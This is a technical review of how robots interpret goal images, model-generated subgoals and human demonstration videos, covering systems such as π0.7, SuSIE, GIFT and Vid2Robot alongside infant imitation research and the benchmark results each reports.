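Larger models still fail often when their task is a photo, but recent papers mostly report overall success rates, which do not distinguish grasping the wrong object from dropping the right one. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, built a world model with 8 billion parameters and used it to plan towards a single goal photo. The model converts the photo into a grid of features, z_g, with one set of numbers for each small patch of the image. It then predicts the features ẑ that would result from many candidate series of actions, and the robot follows the series with the smallest value of

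‖ẑ − z_g‖₁

The goal-matching score sums the absolute differences over the whole grid of patches. It has no term for relevance, so a displaced newspaper can count as much as a displaced cup if it changes as many patches by the same amount. The robot's own arm counts too. In a simulated pushing test, the arm had the same pose at the start and in the goal image, so only the object's position differed. Otherwise a planner could have made much of the picture match by moving the arm into place and ignoring the object.

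On a real arm, the 8-billion-parameter model grasped the object in 67% of attempts, lifted it in 50%, and completed pick-and-place in 27%. This is progress over *V-JEPA 2* (2025), an earlier model of the same type that needed three photos in sequence for pick-and-place, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in position. π0.5, a VLA that was given text instead, scored 5%, 0% and 53% on the same three tasks. Zholus and colleagues caution that the models' training differed too much for a direct comparison. They also suspect that verbs such as "lift" were rare in the data used to adapt π0.5, a problem that goal photos avoid because they contain no verbs.

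Comparing images patch by patch can miss progress toward the goal, a problem separate from misread intent and unfamiliarity. If a mug is so far from its position in the goal picture that the two outlines do not overlap, moving it halfway there may barely change the score. *Slot-JEPA* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead groups patches into regions that roughly follow objects and measures how far each region has to move. In 108 simulated robot-arm tasks, the patch-based planner succeeded 35.2% of the time and the region-based planner 86.1%.

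Both planners received the same kind of goal images, and the patch-based one also got the true target position until the gripper was within 30 cm of it. A better prediction network alone raised the patch-based planner's success rate to 58.3%, so the region-based comparison does not account for the whole gain. Poor prediction was only part of the problem, though. Even when Wen and colleagues computed the patch-based score from real camera frames after each move, it tracked the gripper's distance from the goal much less closely than the region-based score did.

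Success also depends heavily on the policy, even when the goal image is correct. In a simulator, *Goal Images Are Control Targets* gave two existing policies true images of the finished scene, and they succeeded in 73.6% and 39.0% of single-step tasks. Differences in the images or tasks can't explain that gap. However, both policies had learned from subgoal images, so a single final image was somewhat unfamiliar to them.

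Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap when a real robot arranged desserts. Their version of π0.5, adapted to take goal images, succeeded in 18% of attempts with familiar desserts and plates and 5% with unfamiliar ones. Act2Goal succeeded in 75% and 48%, which suggests that the photos contained enough information and that π0.5 failed to use it. On four simulated tasks, Act2Goal's average success fell from about 65% in familiar scenes to 21% in unfamiliar ones, even though the goal images came from successful runs in the same test scenes. Unfamiliarity probably explains much of that drop, but irrelevant detail in the goal images may also have contributed if the harder scenes were more cluttered.

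## What changes when a model draws the goal picture itself?

Many systems have a second model draw the goal picture so that nobody has to stage a photo. The user types an instruction, an image generator or world model draws how the scene should look next, and the policy moves the robot towards that scene. The picture contains details that the user never specified and the generator filled in.

### From sentence to picture to action

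Much of this design comes from SuSIE, the system in *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (2023). It works in a loop:

1. An image-editing model takes the current camera image and the instruction, and draws the scene as it should look 20 time steps later.
2. A policy that takes goal images chooses actions to reach that scene.
3. The editor takes a new camera image and draws the next subgoal.

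The two models can learn from different data. The editor needs captioned videos but no robot actions, so it can learn from videos of people. The policy does need robot actions, but its data can be uncaptioned because hindsight relabelling provides the goals.

If g is the picture, the two stages together give

P(action | scene, text) = sum over g of P(g | scene, text) × P(action | scene, g)

For "put the cup on the shelf", P(g | scene, text) covers many goal images, with the cup at either end of the shelf and its handle pointing in any direction. In practice, the system generates one of these images and acts on it. That image has to show the handle pointing in a particular direction, and the policy can't tell from it that the user asked only for the cup to be on the shelf.

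This is often harmless. If the user doesn't care which way the handle points, any direction will do, and a definite target may be easier to reach than a vague one. The generator also starts from the current camera image, so a good generator leaves the kettle and the newspaper where they are, which is usually what the user wants. But if it draws the wrong mug on the shelf or moves the kettle, the policy can't distinguish these errors from what the user requested.

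### How π0.7 uses subgoals

π0.7, which Physical Intelligence published in April 2026, applies this design on a large scale. The policy is a VLA with about 5 billion parameters, and a separate world model with 14 billion parameters draws the subgoals. Ai and colleagues started from BAGEL, an existing image generator, and trained it further on robot recordings and first-person human videos with carefully labelled steps. The world model receives the current camera images and an instruction for the current step, such as "open the fridge door". It then draws the end of that step as several cameras would see it, including the ones on the robot's wrists. The wrist views show how the gripper should hold an object, which a photo of the finished scene leaves out.

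The system requests a new subgoal image whenever the step changes, or after four seconds if the step hasn't changed. Each image takes 1.25 seconds to draw on four H100 processors, and the robot keeps working from the old one in the meantime. Replacing the images often should limit the harm from a bad one, and it gives the robot little time to keep adjusting an object to match one image exactly.

The policy received subgoals in only 25% of training examples. Ai and colleagues explain that it learned much faster with them because predicting actions became close to an *inverse dynamics* problem, which means finding the action that leads from one known state to another. If the policy has a picture of the gripper around the fridge handle a second later, few next movements are possible. It can find them without working out what the user wants because the world model has already interpreted the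 instruction.

Some training subgoals were real frames from later in the same recording. The world model generated the others, so that the policy would learn to handle flaws in generated images. Training also randomly omitted parts of the prompt, so π0.7 can run with or without subgoals.

The prompt also includes labels for how well to do the task. Each training run has a speed label, based on its length, and a quality score from 1 to 5. Another label marks segments where the robot made a mistake, such as missing a grasp. When the robot is in use, the prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only about 15% of recorded runs of that task matched.

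These labels specify how neatly to fold, which "fold the shirt" leaves open because the training data contains both neat and sloppy folding. In one experiment, Ai and colleagues trained eight models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the laundry recordings, with and without the labels. Adding the worse recordings kept improving the models trained with labels, but could make those trained without labels worse. However, the company's annotators set the standard of quality, and a user may have a different idea of a well-folded shirt.

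### A picture against the habits in the data

The strongest evidence that generated pictures can reduce ambiguity comes from a test that Ai and colleagues call "Reverse Fridge to Microwave". The training data contained many runs in which a robot moved food from a fridge to a microwave, but the researchers collected none in the other direction, which is what they then asked the robot to do. A policy trained on one-sided data often ignores the instruction and repeats the familiar task. Earlier models from the same company did poorly on this test, and generated subgoal pictures were critical to π0.7's success.

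A likely reason is that the two models learned different things. The world model was trained on enough web images to draw food going into a fridge, even though no robot had been recorded doing this task. The policy then only had to find the movements that led to the pictured scene.

However, "take the food from the microwave to the fridge" is clear to a person. The ambiguity arose because the policy had learned only a weak connection between those words and the right actions. So the test shows that a picture can help a robot follow a clear instruction, but not that a generator can work out what the user left unsaid. Subgoals also improved performance in a test with unusual descriptions, such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup". That test has the same limit, because a person would know that this means the spoon.

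Subgoal images made little difference on short new tasks such as wiping a pair of headphones, but they helped considerably when a large industrial robot had to fold shirts, a task that only smaller robots had performed in the training data. With them, π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time, about the same as the 80.6% achieved by ten experienced human operators trying the task on that robot for the first time. The images showed a grasp that suits a larger arm, which the instruction "fold the shirt" doesn't specify. Overall, Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar ones.

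### What the picture adds to more detailed text

Breaking a task into steps may help a robot even without a picture. *Scaling World Model for Hierarchical Manipulation Policies* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with VISTA, a system whose world model writes a short instruction and draws a goal image for each step. The paper compared VISTA with the text-guided π0 and with a version of π0 that used step-by-step instructions but no goal images.

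All three policies learned from two hours of recordings of a real robot picking up and placing five objects. The main test used 21 new objects in 63 new scenes, with three attempts per scene. VISTA succeeded in 69% of attempts and π0 in 14%. A smaller test with new target objects in otherwise familiar scenes separates the effects of text and pictures:

| Policy | Reached the right object | Completed the task |
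|---|---|---|
| π0, one instruction | 40% | 4% |
| π0, an instruction for each step | 73% | 31% |
| VISTA, step instructions and pictures | 100% | 67% |

More detailed text helped a lot, and pictures helped further, especially once the robot had reached the object. In one scene, π0 grasped a grape when told to pick up a red milk carton. With step-by-step instructions, it went to the carton but couldn't grasp it properly, while VISTA succeeded. In another, the robot had to pick up a soda bottle. The closest object in its training data was a cola can, and both versions of π0 tried to grasp the bottle like a can. VISTA's picture showed a grasp that suited the bottle.

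When both the objects and the scene were familiar, the pictures made no clear difference (93% for VISTA, 96% for π0). The large gain elsewhere may also come partly from the world model's training on 1.2 million robot recordings, which exposed it to many more objects. All the real-robot tests were pick-and-place. Qian and colleagues note that VISTA can fail when a drawn subgoal is too far from where the step should end.

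In Act2Goal, the user supplies the goal image and a world model generates only the scenes leading up to it, close together at first and further apart nearer the goal. Zhou and colleagues report that Act2Goal wrote familiar words on a whiteboard in 93% of attempts and new words in 90%. It was much less reliable at inserting parts into holes, succeeding in 45% of attempts and in 30% for a new version of the task. The goal image specifies how the result should look, but not which route the user would prefer.

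### When the picture is wrong

Image generators make some of the same mistakes as robots. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* gives examples from its generator, SGE-Goal. When the instruction concerned a yellow duck hidden in a box, SGE-Goal selected a yellow pepper instead. It also placed a fork on a pot instead of to the left of it, and drew a magenta block where the robot had just picked up a blue one. A policy that followed the choice of the pepper would handle it correctly, but it would be the wrong object.

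Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, measured how much such errors matter. GIFT is a method for adding goal images to existing VLAs with a small amount of extra training. The system draws one picture at the start and uses it throughout the task. The researchers kept the trained policy fixed and changed only the source of the picture. These are the success rates on four groups of simulated tasks, next to those of OpenVLA, the original model, which receives only text:

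| Tasks | Text only | SuSIE's picture | GIFT's picture | True final image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 84.7% | 48.6% | 89.5% | 89.9% |
| Different objects | 88.4% | 60.5% | 90.6% | 92.1% |
| Different goals | 79.2% | 58.1% | 88.6% | 88.1% |
| Long tasks | 53.7% | 20.9% | 56.0% | 56.5% |

The policy did almost as well with goal images generated by GIFT as with true images. With images generated by SuSIE, it did much worse than the original model did without any image, even though the policy still received the correct instruction. Some of that drop may come from the unfamiliar look of SuSIE's images rather than from wrong objects or positions, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

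A good goal picture also doesn't help a model that lacks the skill to do the task. In another simulator, OpenVLA failed every attempt to put an apple in a drawer, and its success rate stayed at 0% when Fang and colleagues added goal images.

### Which errors matter most?

*Goal Images Are Control Targets* examines which properties of a picture make it useful to a robot. The researchers gave images from nine generators to the same two policies that they tested with true final images, without retraining either policy. An automatic evaluator scored the images on 15 dimensions, including whether the right object had moved, whether it had reached the right end state, whether other objects had changed, and how realistic the image looked. The evaluator agreed with human judgments 91.7% of the time.

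They ran these tests in CALVIN, a simulated desk with blocks, a drawer and other objects, using tasks of one to five steps. In longer tasks, each generated picture became the starting point for drawing the next. The results for GR-MG, a policy that also receives the instruction, were as follows:

| Source of the goal image | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| True final image | 73.6% | not tested |
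| SGE-Goal | 73.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 63.3% | 4.4% |
| SuSIE | 55.8% | 1.0% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext, without SGE-Goal's training | 50.3% | 2.6% |
| No image, text only | 59.0% | 0.2% |

On single steps, images from SuSIE and the untrained FLUX.1 Kontext were again worse than no image.

Generators that more often showed the right object and the right end state led to more successful robots. A rank correlation of 1 means that a score puts the generators in the same order as their success rates, and 0 means no relationship. For the two policies, the rank correlations of object and end-state correctness with success were between 0.88 and 0.95. A realistic picture can still show the wrong mug on the shelf, and the correlations for realism were only 0.25 and 0.07.

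These correlations rest on only nine generators, and they don't explain the whole result. SGE-Goal and Gemini 3 Pro Image scored nearly the same on choosing the object (0.36 and 0.35) and on the end state (0.46 for both). Yet the robot's average success over the five task lengths was 49.6% with SGE-Goal and 26.2% with Gemini, so something other than these two scores must account for most of the gap.

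One possible explanation for the gap is how SGE-Goal draws. It first marks the region that contains the object, then predicts the region where the object should end up, and then draws the picture. Its training penalises changes outside those two regions, which gives it a rough rule about what should stay the same. Small unwanted changes can accumulate when each picture is the basis for the next. Without the predicted end region, success on five-step tasks fell from 30.9% to 3.5%. SGE-Goal had also trained on about 22,000 examples from CALVIN, while Gemini 3 Pro Image is a general-purpose editor, so familiarity with the simulator's look may also explain part of the gap.

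A third policy shows that the effect of a picture depends on how the policy learned to use it. The researchers trained this one on both goal images and instructions, but only one at a time. Given just a picture, it succeeded 15.6% to 35.6% of the time, depending on the generator. When it also received the correct instruction, the range narrowed to 45.3% to 49.3%, because the policy largely ignored the picture. The quality of the picture would therefore make little difference to such a policy.

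### Why Gemini came first on another benchmark

The generators ranked differently on SIMPLER-Bridge, a simulator designed to resemble real robot footage. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* reports success rates of 12.5% with Gemini 3 Pro Image, 10.4% and 8.3% with two versions of SGE-Goal, and 7.3% with SuSIE. Each generator had 96 attempts, so Gemini's lead over the better version of SGE-Goal is 12 successes to 10, which could easily be chance.

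The benchmarks also differ in ways that would favour Gemini here. SIMPLER-Bridge has the textures and lighting of real scenes, which are closer to the web images Gemini learned from than CALVIN's simple graphics are. Its four tasks each have a single step, so errors can't build up from one picture to the next. Gemini also scored highest for showing the right end state on this kind of footage (0.56, against 0.45 for the better SGE-Goal version), although SGE-Goal was better at choosing the object. The general finding therefore held, with correlations of 0.85 for the object, 0.66 for the end state and 0.02 for realism.

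The success rates are low for all the generators, perhaps because the policy was trained on subgoals but received only one picture per task. Fang and colleagues report 31.9% for the SuSIE system on the same four tasks, more than four times the rate above, though other differences in the set-up may have contributed to the gap.

### Rejecting bad subgoals

One way to catch a bad goal picture is to generate several and choose between them. *GHIL-Glue* (Hatch, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2024) took this approach because generators sometimes went "off-task", producing a scene that followed plausibly from the current one but didn't bring the robot closer to completing the instruction. Following one such subgoal could make the next ones worse. In one run, SuSIE's subgoal stopped matching the instruction while the robot was moving a red pepper to a bowl, and the robot hesitated and dropped the pepper.

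Their filter is a classifier that takes the current image, a candidate subgoal and the instruction, and estimates the probability that moving from one image to the other makes progress on the task. Its positive examples come from successful recordings. The negative examples are the same kind of data with something changed:

- an instruction from a different moment or task
- a subgoal from somewhere else in the data
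- the two images in reverse order, so that the robot appears to undo its progress

When the robot is running, the generator draws four to eight candidates, and the policy receives the one with the highest score.

GHIL-Glue also changes how the policy is trained. Training software often crops images and shifts their colours at random, usually in the same way for the current image and the goal. Hatch and colleagues applied different changes to each, so that the policy would learn to cope with generated subgoals whose colours or sharpness don't match the camera's.

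In CALVIN, SuSIE completed an average of 2.94 out of five tasks in a row. The filter alone raised this to only 2.96, the separate image changes alone to 3.51, and both together to 3.69. So for SuSIE, the look of the pictures was initially a bigger problem than their content, and choosing better pictures made little difference until the policy could use them. The filter was more useful for UniPi, which generates a short video. It alone raised UniPi's average from 1.02 to 1.36. On a real robot, the complete method increased SuSIE's successes from 65 to 84 out of 120, but the researchers didn't test the two parts separately there.

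The filter can catch only some errors. It always passes on the highest-scoring candidate, even if all of them are bad. The instruction is also its only information about what the user wants. If the user asks for "the mug" to be put on the shelf and there are two mugs, a picture of either one on the shelf shows progress, so a high score doesn't mean that the generator chose the mug the user had in mind.

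A picture can also show the right scene but one the robot can't reach in time. *PILOT* (2026) takes evenly spaced frames from a generated video as subgoals, and notes that these can be "unreachable or poorly timed". It uses a separate world model to predict the results of the robot's possible actions and check which are feasible. This helps with physical errors, but picking up the wrong mug can also be feasible, so the check wouldn't catch that mistake.

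*GHOST* (2026) uses a gripper position as the subgoal instead of a picture. Its planner predicts where the gripper should be in three dimensions, and the policy receives that position as a heatmap over the camera image. This removes the lighting, the newspaper and most other accidental details from the subgoal. The planner still has to choose a mug, though, and if it chose the wrong one, the policy would receive a gripper position for that mug.

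## Which parts of a demonstration is the robot meant to copy?

A demonstration video can show some details that a goal image leaves out. When Liu and colleagues had a robot put a melon on one of two locker layers, the finished scenes looked the same, but a video would show which layer the person chose. A video also shows the order of the steps, the path of the hand, where the hand touches each object and which tool the person uses. The robot has to work out which of these details matter, because any movement in the video may have been required, merely convenient, or accidental.

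### Five levels of copying

Suppose someone spills coffee during a phone call. They hold the phone in their right hand, so they use their left to move a cup aside, wipe the table with a blue cloth and put the cup back. Their sleeve also drags a pen a few centimetres. A two-armed robot watches a video of this and then has to deal with a similar spill.

| What the robot copies | What it does |
|---|---|
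| Joint motion | Bends its arms as the person did, with the right gripper raised beside its head. If its arms are longer, the cloth may miss the table. |
| Object motion | Moves the cup and the cloth along the same paths, with whichever arm suits it. |
| Sequence of steps | Moves the cup, wipes, and puts the cup back, but chooses its own strokes. |
| End result | Leaves the table dry and the cup in its place, in any order that works. |
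| Purpose | Makes the table usable again, with a sponge if there is no cloth. |

Even after a level is chosen, the robot has to decide which details count. If it copies object motion, for example, it still has to decide whether to pick up a phone and drag the pen. Higher levels allow more freedom but require more guessing about what the person wanted. If the person was trying to keep the coffee away from a laptop, moving the laptop would have served that purpose better than a thorough wipe.

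A robot can rarely copy a person's exact joint motion, because its body is different. In *Robot see, robot do* (DiPietro, 2025), Cornell researcher Sanjiban Choudhury explains that earlier methods for learning from video failed when the person moved differently from the robot. His group's system, RHyME, searches a bank of earlier videos for similar actions, such as grasping a cup, and uses them to connect the new video to movements the robot can make. The group reports that RHyME raised task success by more than 50% compared with previous methods.

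### What a video does not show

Force is hard to judge even from a video. He and Xu note that ordinary human video lacks contact measurements, though recordings made with special instruments can include them. The person wiping the table may be pressing lightly to avoid scratching the varnish, but a harder wipe might look almost the same.

A video also leaves out the person's reasons and the alternatives they rejected. They may have picked the blue cloth because the white one is for dishes, or because the blue one was closer. The white cloth may not be in the frame. Some constraints leave no visible sign. A person who avoids bleach because the table is marble looks the same as a person who has no bleach, so a robot with bleach within reach would not learn from more videos of careful people that it shouldn't use bleach on marble.

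Sometimes a viewer can infer what is missing. The developmental psychologist György Gergely made this case to roboticists in a conference talk, *What should a robot learn from an infant?* He describes a "principle of rational action", the assumption that people reach their goals by the most efficient means their situation allows. The principle connects a goal, an action and the constraints on the action, so a viewer who knows two of them can often infer the third. For example, if a hand takes a long way round to reach a cup, something is probably in the way.

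Gergely describes an experiment in which 12-month-olds watched an animation of a small circle jumping over an obstacle to reach a large circle. Once the obstacle was removed, the infants looked longer at the same jump than at a new, straight path, which suggests that the now unnecessary jump surprised them. Another group had first seen the circle jump with no obstacle present, and these infants looked equally long at both paths.

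### The head-touch experiments

The best-known test of whether infants use this principle when imitating uses a lamp that lights up when pressed. In a 1988 study by Andrew Meltzoff, an adult pressed the lamp with his forehead. A week later, 8 of 12 infants aged 14 months did the same, although using a hand would have been easier.

In 2002, Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király varied whether the adult had a reason to use the head. For some infants, the adult pretended to be cold and held a blanket closed with both hands. For others, the adult's hands were free. Far fewer infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were occupied. The researchers concluded that infants are more likely to copy an odd action when the demonstrator seems to have chosen it freely than when circumstances explain it.

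Bayes' rule shows why this would be sensible. Suppose an infant starts out thinking it equally likely that the lamp needs a head touch and that any touch will do. If any touch will do, an adult with free hands might use their head 5% of the time, and an adult with occupied hands 80% of the time. If the lamp needs a head touch, both adults would always use their heads. The probability that the head matters is then

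- hands free: 1 / (1 + 0.05) ≈ 0.95
- hands occupied: 1 / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.56

These percentages are invented, but they show that the same action can be strong evidence in one situation and almost none in another. In the wiping video, the phone explains why the person used their left hand, so the robot has little reason to think the left hand matters.

Later studies raise doubts about whether infants really reason this way. In *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) reproduced the original difference but suspected that the blanket had distracted the infants. In another condition, the adult wore the blanket throughout a five-minute warm-up so that the infants would be used to it. Her hands were still occupied during the head touch, yet 11 of 15 infants copied it. When her hands were free but two bright smiley faces stood on the table, 8 of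 15 copied it. Fewer infants copied it than without the faces, but the difference could have been due to chance.

*Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) reports no difference between the free-hands and covered-hands conditions. It also summarises a successful replication by Király and colleagues.

| Study | Children compared | Copied, hands free | Copied, hands occupied or covered |
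|---|---|---|---|
| Gergely, Bekkering and Király | 27 | 69% | 21% |
| Beisert and colleagues | 28 | 71% | 29% |
| Király and colleagues | 34 | 65% | 24% |
| Heimann and colleagues | 63 | 46% | 46% |

The failed replication had the most children, but unlike in the original, the adult put on the blanket without shivering or mentioning the cold, so the infants may not have understood why her hands were covered. Heimann and colleagues point out, however, that an earlier study found selective copying without spoken cues in 12-month-olds who saw an adult with her hands tied to the table.

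Markus Paulus and colleagues offered another explanation, that infants copy a head touch more readily when the adult's posture matches their own. Infants lean on their hands to bend forward, and only the adult with free hands had her hands on the table. Buttelmann and Zmyj argue in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* (2012) that other explanations fit those results too. Posture also doesn't explain why so many infants copied the adult once they were used to the blanket.

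So infants sometimes copy selectively, but it is unclear whether they do it by reasoning about constraints. A robot could reason that way whether or not infants do, as long as it recognises that the phone kept the right hand busy.

### Why people copy needless steps

Older children and adults often copy steps that clearly do nothing, which psychologists call *over-imitation*. In a 2005 study, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten used a transparent puzzle box that held a reward. Children aged three and four copied even the steps they could see had no effect, while chimpanzees went straight for the reward. When chimpanzees couldn't see the mechanism, they copied all the steps about as often as children did, according to the 2023 review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*.

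Adults also copy useless actions. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. A team member posing as a visitor opened it with a mixture of useful and useless actions as real visitors approached. Most of the children and adults who watched then copied every useless action, although nobody had asked them to and they didn't know they were in an experiment. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* (2012) notes that adults copy useless tool actions more faithfully than preschool children do.

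People may copy needless steps because they wrongly believe the steps are necessary. But *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (2014) notes that many studies have found that children copy such steps from about 14 months of age, even when there is visible evidence that the steps do nothing. People may also copy them for social reasons, such as wanting to do things the way others do.

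Copying can also be a reasonable precaution for someone who doesn't know how a device works. If p is the probability that a step is needed, L the cost of wrongly leaving it out and c the cost of doing it, the step is worth copying when

p × L > c

If the step takes ten seconds and skipping it could cause half an hour of cleaning, it is worth copying whenever p is above about 0.6%. The chimpanzees' behaviour fits this rule, because seeing inside the box makes p close to zero for the useless steps. For a robot, c also includes the risk of performing the step, which could be high if the step involves carrying boiling water.

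### The Imitator Game

In *The Imitator Game*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around a similar set of levels. A robot watches a video of a person doing a task and then attempts it in its own scene, which may differ from the person's. In their main example, the person makes tea by steeping a tea bag.

| Level | What is different in the robot's scene | What the robot can still copy |
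|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The motion |
| L1 | The tea bag is in front instead of on the right | The final state of each object |
| L2 | There are loose tea leaves instead of a tea bag | The task, making tea |
| L3 | There is only matcha powder, which needs mixing | The purpose, making a drink |

The dataset contains more than 20,000 pairs of human and robot recordings, about 11,700 with real robots and 10,000 in a simulator. They cover more than 50 tasks in homes, shops, restaurants, warehouses, hospitals and laboratories. The same human video is used for all four levels, and no policy receives the level as an input.

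The researchers trained nine types of policy on this data. Four were VLAs (OpenVLA, RDT-1B, GR00T-N1.6 and π0.5), which received a detailed written description of the video. Two, XSkill and UniSkill, learned a shared representation of human and robot skills. The other three, ACT, Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT, received a numerical summary of the video. Using different video encoders brought the total to 15 versions. The researchers tested all 15 in the simulator and four of them on real robots.

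Ten volunteers judged the rollouts. On each screen, a volunteer saw the human video next to two robot attempts from the same scene, without knowing which policies produced them or what the level was. They rated each attempt as a success, a partial success or a failure, scored how well it imitated the person from 0 to 10, and chose the better one. They made 15,000 comparisons in simulation and 5,000 with real robots. Only one person judged each screen, and the paper gives no measure of how often the judges agreed.

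The clearest drop came at L3 on real robots. These are the success rates on five tasks that were absent from the main training data, after extra training on ten robot demonstrations per task:

| Policy | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 44% | 35% | 37% | 28% |
| XSkill | 53% | 57% | 56% | 29% |
| ACT | 37% | 37% | 33% | 33% |
| Diffusion Policy | 33% | 37% | 29% | 25% |
| Average | 42% | 42% | 39% | 29% |

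On five tasks from the main training data, the average was also steady at about 54% from L0 to L2 and fell to 39% at L3. Zhou, Cai and colleagues conclude that the decisive barrier is using a different kind of object for the same purpose. But XSkill accounts for about two-thirds of the drop from L2 to L3 in the table, and ACT's score did not drop.

The drop also did not appear in two other parts of the study. Without the ten extra demonstrations, real robots succeeded about as often at L3 (22%) as at L0 (21%), though both rates are so low that a difference would be hard to see. In the simulator, the policies with extra training did worst at L2 (37%) and nearly as well at L3 (54%) as at L0 (58%). The researchers attribute the simulator results to their scene design, which also switched the arm that had to do the task at L2 and included many L3 objects that could be handled much like the originals.

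Real substitutes differ in weight, shape and grip, so a robot can identify the purpose and still drop the object. When the task was to put a remote control in a box, policies at L3 often grasped it sensibly but put it in the wrong place, didn't lift it high enough or let go too early. Only the wrong placement suggests that the robot misidentified the task. The training data included L3 examples with one fixed substitution per task, so a policy could learn the substitute from those examples instead of inferring it. *Entangle*, discussed in the next section, also tests substituted tools.

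Policies did much worse on new tasks without the extra demonstrations. The best policy reached 13% in the simulator, and XSkill reached 29% on real robots. Training on more tasks improved the three video-based policies on real robots, with XSkill rising from 24% to 33%, but π0.5 stayed at about 4%. Much of π0.5's trouble came from a shaking arm and a gripper that closed too early, so its low score doesn't show that the written description left out the purpose.

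The benchmark assumes that a robot should copy as much as its scene allows. At L0 this means copying the person's motion, so a robot in an identical kitchen should wipe with its left arm. But an identical scene only shows that the robot can copy the motion, and the person on the phone may not care which arm it uses.

### Should a robot copy the intent or the procedure?

Many researchers think that robots should copy what a person is trying to do instead of their exact movements. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Mimic Intent, Not Just Trajectories*, argue that policies adapt poorly because they learn movements without learning the reason for them. Their method, MINT, tries to separate the two by splitting a recorded movement into slow and fast parts:

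1. Cut the recorded actions into short chunks of H steps.
2. Convert each chunk into frequencies, using F_k = sum over h of A_h × cos[(π/H)(h + ½)k], where A_h is the action at step h, counting from 0. Small values of k describe the broad shape of the movement, and large values describe quick corrections.
3. Train a network to summarise each chunk as a series of tokens. The first token alone has to reproduce the frequencies as closely as it can, and later tokens add what is missing.

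The broad shape makes up most of a movement, so the first token learns to represent it. Huang, Zeng and colleagues call this token the "intent token". To transfer a skill, they give the policy the intent token from one demonstration, and the policy fills in the finer movements based on what the robot's camera shows.

In a simulator, this approach succeeded in 77% of attempts at unfamiliar tasks, layouts and longer sequences. Fine-tuning a similar policy on the same single demonstration succeeded in 17%, and replaying the recorded actions in 11%. When only the layout was new, the approach succeeded in 68% of attempts, compared with 8% for fine-tuning and 12% for replay.

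These are strong results for adapting a movement, but the token does not represent intent in the ordinary sense. It comes from recorded robot actions, so a video of a person would not be enough to produce it. Its clusters correspond to movements such as "pick up" and "clockwise rotation". Wiping a table and smoothing a tablecloth could have nearly the same token, although their purposes differ. Pouring from a teapot and turning on a tap would probably have different tokens, even when both fill a cup. In the wiping example, MINT would keep the broad sweep of the arm, which is closer to copying the motion than the purpose.

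The opposite view is that a robot should closely follow the procedure it was shown. The Imitator Game offers some indirect support. Zhou, Cai and colleagues left L3 out of six tasks, in four cases because substitution would be hazardous: pouring liquid medicine, pouring a reagent, stirring a beaker and opening a laboratory container. They did not compare a robot that adapts with one that follows the procedure, so the case for strict copying rests mainly on what can go wrong in such tasks.

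Copying the purpose suits tasks where the result is easy to check and a mistake is easy to fix. A robot that wipes up coffee with a different cloth from the one in the demonstration has done the job if the table is dry and undamaged. Following the procedure is safer when a mistake wouldn't show in the result. A surgical instrument looks the same whether or not someone sterilised it, and a mixture may look right even if the robot added the chemicals in a dangerous order. For a dance or a greeting, the person wants the movements themselves.

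In many tasks, the robot must copy some parts of a demonstration and can vary others. A robot that prepares a chemical solution may have to copy the amounts and the order exactly, but can use either arm and stand on either side of the bench. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* uses a query q to mark which parts of a final scene matter. A demonstration would need similar marks for its steps, paths, forces and tools. A video does not contain these marks, though a few words alongside it could supply some of them.

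## Do video-conditioned robots follow the video they are shown?

Choosing which parts of a demonstration to copy only matters if the video affects what the robot does, and training does not guarantee that. If a policy can easily predict the next movement from the robot's own camera view, it can score well in training without using the video.

### How a video affects the robot's actions

*BC-Z* (2022), by Jang, Irpan and colleagues, presents an earlier policy that shows the basic design. An image network condenses the demonstration video into a list of numbers, which adjust how the policy processes the robot's camera images. An extra training objective links each video's numbers to the matching written instruction.

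Jain, Attarian and colleagues (2024), in *Vid2Robot*, gave the policy more detailed access to the video. It works as follows:

1. The software samples 16 frames from the video and takes the robot's eight latest camera frames.
2. An image network turns each set of frames into 64 tokens.
3. In a step called cross-attention, each token from the robot's view collects information from the video tokens most relevant to it. If the video shows someone picking up an apple, and the robot's view contains an apple, a banana and an orange, this step can single out the apple.
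4. A last network turns the result into the next four movements of the arm.

Each training example paired a video of a task with a robot run of the same task. In more than 90% of the pairs, the video also showed a robot. Besides the usual objective of predicting the recorded actions, the policy was trained on three others. The first aligned frames from the video and the robot run that showed the same stage of the task. The second gave videos of the same task similar representations and videos of different tasks different ones, and the third did the same for videos and written instructions. The policy succeeded in 61% of attempts with all three, compared with 45% when it learned only to predict actions. The text objective accounted for only one or two points of the gain.

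Vid2Robot and BC-Z learned from the same data. In the main test, each policy attempted nine familiar tasks using new videos, with 72 trials for each type of video. When the video showed a robot, Vid2Robot succeeded 54.9% of the time and BC-Z 52.6%. When it showed a person, the rates were 52.8% for Vid2Robot and 30.6% for BC-Z.

The results for single tasks are much less reliable, because each comes from only eight trials. With human videos, Vid2Robot stood a can upright in one of eight trials and BC-Z in four. In a larger test with 314 rollouts on two tasks, Vid2Robot did better, standing the can up 39% of the time against BC-Z's 19%.

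Jain and colleagues also recorded how far each attempt got. Vid2Robot reached the right object in 78% of attempts, grasped it in 65%, and released it in the right place in about 57%, so about half of the failures happened before the robot reached the right object. The failures they describe include the arm blocking the robot's camera, poor grasps on soft or transparent objects, and correct motions performed on the wrong object. They do not count how often each occurred. A wrong-object failure could come from misreading either the video or the scene.

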